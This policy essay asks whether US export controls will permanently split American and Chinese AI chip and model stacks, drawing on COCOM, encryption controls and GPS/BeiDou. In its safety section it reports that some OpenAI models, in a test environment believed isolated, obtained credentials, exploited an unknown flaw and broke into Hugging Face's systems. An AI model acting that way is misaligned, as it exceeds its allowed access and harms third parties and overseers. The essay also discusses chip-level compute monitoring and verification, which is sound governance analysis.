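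Fear of another ban can also keep Chinese buyers from switching to American chips. Suppose a Chinese cloud company could save $30 million a year by replacing its domestic chips with American ones, or $90 million over three years. Moving its software would cost $40 million, so it would gain $50 million if the supply continued. But if Washington cut it off halfway through, it would lose half the savings, pay $40 million to switch back and lose $60 million of business while it waited for new chips. It should therefore keep the domestic chips if it puts the chance of a cut-off above about 34%. If domestic chips improved until the saving was only $15 million a year, that threshold would fall to about 4%. Washington's repeated changes of policy on the H20 and H200 make either probability plausible.

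### Soviet computers

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes computers as among the most tightly controlled goods. In 1951 the Soviet Union built the first working stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe. But *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) estimates that the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

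In 1967 Soviet leaders decided to rely on Western designs, and with their East European allies they built the Ryad computers, modelled on IBM's System/360. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA estimated that the Soviet lag was about seven years in the mid-1970s. It expected Soviet computers of the late 1980s to match Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly 15 years. Copying reduced the risk of failed designs and gave Soviet users access to IBM's software, but it also committed the Soviets to following IBM's later designs.

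The copies were not always compatible with Western products. An East German Ryad ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet Ryad. Soviet factories spaced the pins on their chips 2.5 millimetres apart instead of the Western 2.54. On a chip with 20 pins a side, this difference puts the last pin about three-quarters of a millimetre out of place, so the chips were almost impossible to sell in the West.

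Nearly all Soviet computer makers closed after the Soviet Union broke up, and their customers bought Western machines. Decades of separation had not locked customers in, because Soviet products were too far behind for people to keep choosing them once alternatives were available.

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes", even though officials constantly complained about enforcement and only one of its 17 members, the United States, controlled re-exports. But Soviet decisions also held back the country's computing. Goodman points out that the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had made them a priority, and that Moscow's own travel restrictions kept its specialists from learning abroad. China's stack is much more likely to survive open competition than the Soviet one was, because China has competing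 private companies, customers around the world and programmers who work on the same open-source software as programmers elsewhere.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States regulated most encryption software as a munition. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials generally moved products to the lighter Commerce Department controls if their keys were only 40 bits long. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. Trying every 56-bit key would take it more than two years, and trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

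Foreign companies sold the stronger encryption products that American companies could not freely export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was still growing and spreading to new countries. American companies also found ways round the controls. Computerwoche describes how RSA, a leading encryption company, bought a Japanese firm in 1997 to form a subsidiary outside the American rules, and how Sun Microsystems planned to sell a 128-bit product developed in Moscow.

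The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the United States eased its rules in 1996 and 1998 and removed most of the remaining obstacles in January 2000. No lasting split followed, because American and foreign products largely used the same published algorithms and internet protocols and so could work together. But the controls left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

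Export controls on encryption are a better precedent for controls on AI algorithms and small models than for controls on chips. A few good programmers with ordinary computers could write a substitute for a forbidden encryption product, but they couldn't replace TSMC's chip factories.

### Satellite navigation

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it can still deny the signal to an enemy in a particular region. Europe and China could use GPS but feared losing access to it.

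The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a European satellite navigation system partly because the United States would not share control of GPS. The Commission also worried that a monopolist might start charging and that Europe could not develop an alternative quickly. It thought a joint system would probably be cheapest, but recommended an independent one costing €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

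China began its BeiDou system in 1994. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017) cites a retired Chinese general who said a GPS disruption during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 made the army lose track of some of its missiles. The general called it "an unforgettable humiliation". By Wilson's figures, China spent or planned to spend about $9 billion to $10.6 billion on BeiDou between 1994 and 2020.

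The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but Europe and China went ahead with their own satellite navigation systems, and both now cover the world. These systems have outlasted the restriction, which a permanent split requires, but ordinary users hardly notice the split because their phones combine the signals.

Governments had to negotiate that compatibility. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) explains that Galileo's designers had unknowingly chosen the frequency of a secret American military signal, so the US military could not have jammed Galileo in a war without jamming its own signal. Under a 2004 agreement, Europe rearranged its frequencies and both sides adopted a common design for civilian signals. In 2017 American and Chinese officials signed a *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability*, which confirmed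 that receivers could use new GPS and BeiDou signals together without costing much more.

Such cooperation is easier in navigation than in AI. Satellites broadcast to everyone for free, so a phone can use four systems almost as cheaply as one, but a data centre's operator has to pay for every chip. AI chips are also outdated in a few years, while a navigation system can remain good enough for decades. Politics can interrupt cooperation even in navigation. The US government's page *U.S. Cooperation Efforts* notes that US cooperation with Russia has been on hold since April 2014.

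### What could bring the two stacks back together

Better tools for moving software between chips would weaken lock-in. If AI coding agents cut the cloud company's cost of moving its software each way from $40 million to $10 million, it would switch to American chips unless it thought a cut-off was more than 70% likely. Open-weight models already run on both countries' hardware. Chinese internet companies still try to buy Nvidia chips, which suggests that their programmers are not yet locked in to Huawei.

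A negotiated deal could help too, but only if buyers believed it would last. An agreement that either president could cancel would barely change the cloud company's estimate of the risk. A long notice period would help more. If Washington had to give 18 months' warning before a new ban, the company could order replacements in time and avoid most of the $60 million in lost business.

Distrust helps keep the technology stacks separate. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing surveillance risks, while the Pentagon and other American agencies ban Chinese models from government systems. Such rules tend to last because an official who lifts one gets little credit for cheaper software but a lot of blame if a security breach follows.

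Money already spent on factories has a similar effect. Suppose a Chinese chip sells for $10,000, of which $6,000 pays for the factory and $4,000 for materials, labour and electricity. Once the factory is built, its owner does better by selling at any price above $4,000 than by closing. An American competitor would have to offer far better value to drive the factory out of business, and Beijing could still keep it open with subsidies.

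The separation will probably last longest in chips for the Chinese government, the military and state-funded data centres, which have the strongest security reasons to avoid American products. Private companies would probably use both American and Chinese chips if they could, keeping some from Huawei as insurance. A permanent split between American and Chinese models is less likely, unless each government bans the other country's models or Chinese developers stop publishing their models' weights.

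### What a lasting split would cost

In a 2021 working paper, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that technological decoupling could reduce output by around 5% in many economies. They assumed that rival blocs would trade far fewer high-tech goods, that workers and capital would move into less productive industries, and that less knowledge would cross borders. In 2023 the IMF estimated that splitting world trade could reduce global output by up to 7%, and that adding technological decoupling could bring the loss to 8–12% in some countries.

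These figures cover much more than AI, so they probably overstate the cost of a split limited to AI chips and models. They could understate it if AI becomes a main source of growth, which the 2021 models did not include. The figures describe a permanently lower level of output, not a further fall each year. With a 5% loss, an economy that would have produced $1 trillion a year would produce $950 billion a year.

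The smaller bloc would probably pay more for its chips. A rough rule is that unit costs fall 20% whenever cumulative output doubles. Under that rule, a chipmaker with 80% of a divided market would have unit costs about 7% higher than if it served the whole market, and a chipmaker with the other 20% would have costs about 68% higher. This assumes that neither chipmaker learns from the other, which espionage and published research make unlikely.

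The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American controls have already cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no calculation, and the figure seems high for a period when memory was scarce and Nvidia could sell other customers many of the chips that China didn't get. Suppliers that rely more on Chinese buyers, such as ASML, have more to lose.

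### Two suppliers and the risk of dominance

The leader loses leverage once the follower has its own source of chips. In the earlier worked example, the leader has seven times the follower's computing power, and the follower rents half of its supply from data centres that the leader can cut off. Cutting off that supply adds almost four months to the lead. It would add nothing if the follower used only its own chips.

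BeiDou took away American leverage in the same way. Wilson thinks its most important effect is that China's military can guide its missiles even if the United States denies it GPS.

This independence may leave the follower further behind. If it gave up the rented half without replacing it, it would impose the four-month delay on itself. Separation therefore makes it harder for the leader to widen its lead suddenly in a crisis, but may lengthen that lead in ordinary times. If the follower's own chips stayed weak or scarce, the leader could still gain a decisive advantage, and it would have lost a peaceful way to slow a follower that was cutting corners on safety.

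Two stacks could also leave each leader dominant within its own bloc. A country that has spent heavily on American chips and trained its engineers to use them can't quickly switch to Huawei when Washington makes demands, and a country that relies on Huawei would have the same problem with Beijing. Customers would benefit from having two suppliers only if switching were practical.

### Safety across two stacks

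The Cairo Review argues that the controls prevent a global safety regime, because no such regime could work without China. The controls do make cooperation harder, but some cooperation doesn't depend on shared hardware. For example, British and American institutes published their tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. Closed models and countries' bans on each other's models would obstruct such tests more than separate chips would.

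MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for testing models before release, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The United States could require services that host open-weight models to check that foreign models have passed the tests, and China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. The two governments would start by sharing information about risks and test methods. The proposal could work for released models, but it would miss the stronger ones that developers keep for internal use.

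Reports of accidents would be useful to both sides whatever chips they used. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to poor containment, and a Chinese developer could make the same mistake. A confidential channel for such reports would let companies share the lesson without publishing details that help attackers.

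Checking compliance with a treaty is much harder, because each side would have to trust measurements from the other's chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One proposal would put 10,000 security blocks on each chip to count calculations and stop the chip when its allowance ran out. The blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100, but trust is a harder problem. The US government would suspect blocks designed by Huawei, and the Chinese government already suspects American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20.

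Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Inspectors could then examine a random sample in a jointly supervised laboratory. If 1% of the chips had altered meters, a sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time. Each side would have to disclose enough of its chip design for the other to recognise an alteration. Sampling also would not find data centres that a government had not declared.

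Other methods don't require trust in the chips. Inspectors can measure a site's electricity use, and infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre, but neither shows whether the computers are training AI or forecasting the weather. Software that also looks at network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but it could still produce many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 computing jobs were AI training and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others. The results would be worse if a government were trying to hide its training.

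### Trading chips for inspections

Countries could gain access to chips in return for accepting inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. The agreement would start with a register that gave every chip an identity number, then add transfer records and random audits, and later build monitoring features into the chips.

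The United States could now offer a yearly allowance of one million H100-equivalents, which would more than double the supply that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. If Huawei's output grew tenfold, it would add only about 11%. The offer therefore becomes less persuasive as the Chinese stack improves, while the technology for checking compliance takes years to build. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

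Beijing might refuse anyway, as it already keeps most licensed H200s out of the mainland. It would have more reason to accept if the United States submitted to the same inspections. Belfield's agreement could in principle bind the United States too, because most of its AI chips come from Taiwan. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to cut off the country that protects it, so the threat of losing chips would fall mainly on China and other importers.

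Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce the risk of cheating. If the United States supplied 250,000 H100-equivalents every three months and stopped when China blocked an inspection, China would keep the chips it had already received but lose the rest. China would need a comparable safeguard, such as a stock of spare parts or the right to resume unrestricted training if deliveries stopped. The two countries could begin with identity numbers, electricity readings and random audits, none of which requires new chips.
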